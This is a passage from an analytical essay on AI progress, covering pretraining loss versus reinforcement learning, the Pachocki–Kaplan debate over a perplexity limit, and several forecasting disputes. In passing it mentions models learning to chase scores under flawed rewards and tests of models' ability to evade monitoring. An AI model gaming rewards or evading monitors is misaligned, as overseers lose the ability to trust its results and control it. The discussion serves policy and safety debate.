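Langford's second forecast, that memory, skill formation, information gathering and optimised decision making would need substantial shifts in core algorithms, is harder to grade. It looks wrong for information gathering, since LaMDA was already generating search queries in 2022 and current assistants use tools within the same kind of transcript. Decision making has also improved greatly through more reinforcement learning. He was closer to the truth about memory. A deployed model usually keeps new information only in its transcript or saved notes, and making a new skill permanent still generally takes further training.

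Rewards for checkable answers can fairly support either Langford's list of ingredients or his forecast of new algorithms, but not both. DeepSeek's method, like OpenAI's in 2022, makes well-rewarded replies more likely. The main changes were the source of the reward and the amount of training. If this counts as more of Langford's third ingredient, his list holds up well and his forecast does badly. If it counts as a new core algorithm, the forecast looks better but the list was incomplete.

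### Can one number track the progress?

Comparing pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, with the finished models' test scores can show how much each ingredient contributed after 2023. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, started an argument about this in November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 gives about 2.1.

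Pachocki describes AI development much as Langford does. Developers build a large computer, train a predictor on a huge amount of text, and then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out its latent abilities. Pachocki thinks pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities, and therefore proposes perplexity as a shared measure of general intelligence.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Figures from his reply, given in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), show how much that matters. The figures use Anthropic's version of an index that puts many tests on one scale.

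| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also rose, from 130 to 133 to 140, at almost the same loss.

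Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* likewise found that progress sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, so we can't tell from the timing which of these caused the speedup. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

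Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In 2026, though, pretraining began to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, near the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

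A bend in a curve doesn't show what caused it. gw (2026) objects in a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and could have applied the delayed research all at once in early 2026, with plenty of spare computing power. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automated research to a smaller extent.

Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its measurements for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 120-byte passage of code into 40 tokens and another splits it into 36. If the first model has an average loss of 0.90 per token and the second 1.00, both have a total loss of 36. They predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would remove the difference, and Microsoft's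 AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting scores that way. Microsoft had OpenAI's tokenizer and test text, so it could make one direct comparison. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code either. If the floor is 0.61, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 removes half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.31, the same improvement removes only a quarter. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. That may be true, but without knowing where the floor is, it is hard to say what result would contradict it.

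Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes this. Mowshowitz adds that lower loss and better mathematics arrived together when everything was improving, so the lower loss may not have caused the better mathematics. A fairer test would give base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning, then compare them on problems chosen beforehand.

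Much of the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan is about policy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to perplexity that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that people could game such a limit and that it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. The limit would also have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

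### Whether to expect another jump

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had helped invent RLHF, argued about whether AI progress would be sudden in a series of written debates in late 2021. Christiano expected slightly weaker but already valuable versions to come before powerful AI, because many people would be working on any profitable improvement. Yudkowsky thought steady improvement in the technology could still produce abrupt changes in its abilities, as systems crossed thresholds nobody had identified.

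Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views gave different odds. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, so if these figures represent the two views well, the result should at least double the odds on his view relative to Christiano's. This is modest evidence, and it bears more on how fast AI improves than on whether it improves suddenly. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point the year before, which is the kind of warning Christiano's view predicts.

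Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a jump of another kind. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said that language models get their power mainly from imitating human text, and that a qualitatively different kind of AI will eventually replace them. It would work more like a brain, using reinforcement learning and making plans with its own model of the world. Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but he has stopped using the word because a system can keep improving without becoming good at everything, as chess programs do. He now says that language models will never match people in some respects, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data. When pressed, he admitted that he would probably have been surprised by what they could already do.

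The proofs later that year count against this view, because a solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data. Byrnes could answer that mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because it has an enormous literature and a program can check the results. The forecast could then still hold for work where there is little to imitate and no quick way to tell success from failure. To test it, someone would have to name such tasks before the next models come out.

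Recent forecasts of AI research have missed in both directions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal records with *AI 2027*, a scenario from a group led by Kokotajlo. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo's earlier story had erred in the opposite direction, as it predicted slower progress in assistants than occurred.

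In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind, largely because of the progress in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who joined a debate on Patel's podcast that month, gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Which forecast is more plausible depends partly on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Pachocki thinks there may be simple improvements to pretraining that nobody has noticed yet, and that a surge of progress like the one in mathematics could come as early as 2027. But a computer can check a proof without running an experiment, while a new training method may need a long and expensive run before anyone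 knows whether it works.
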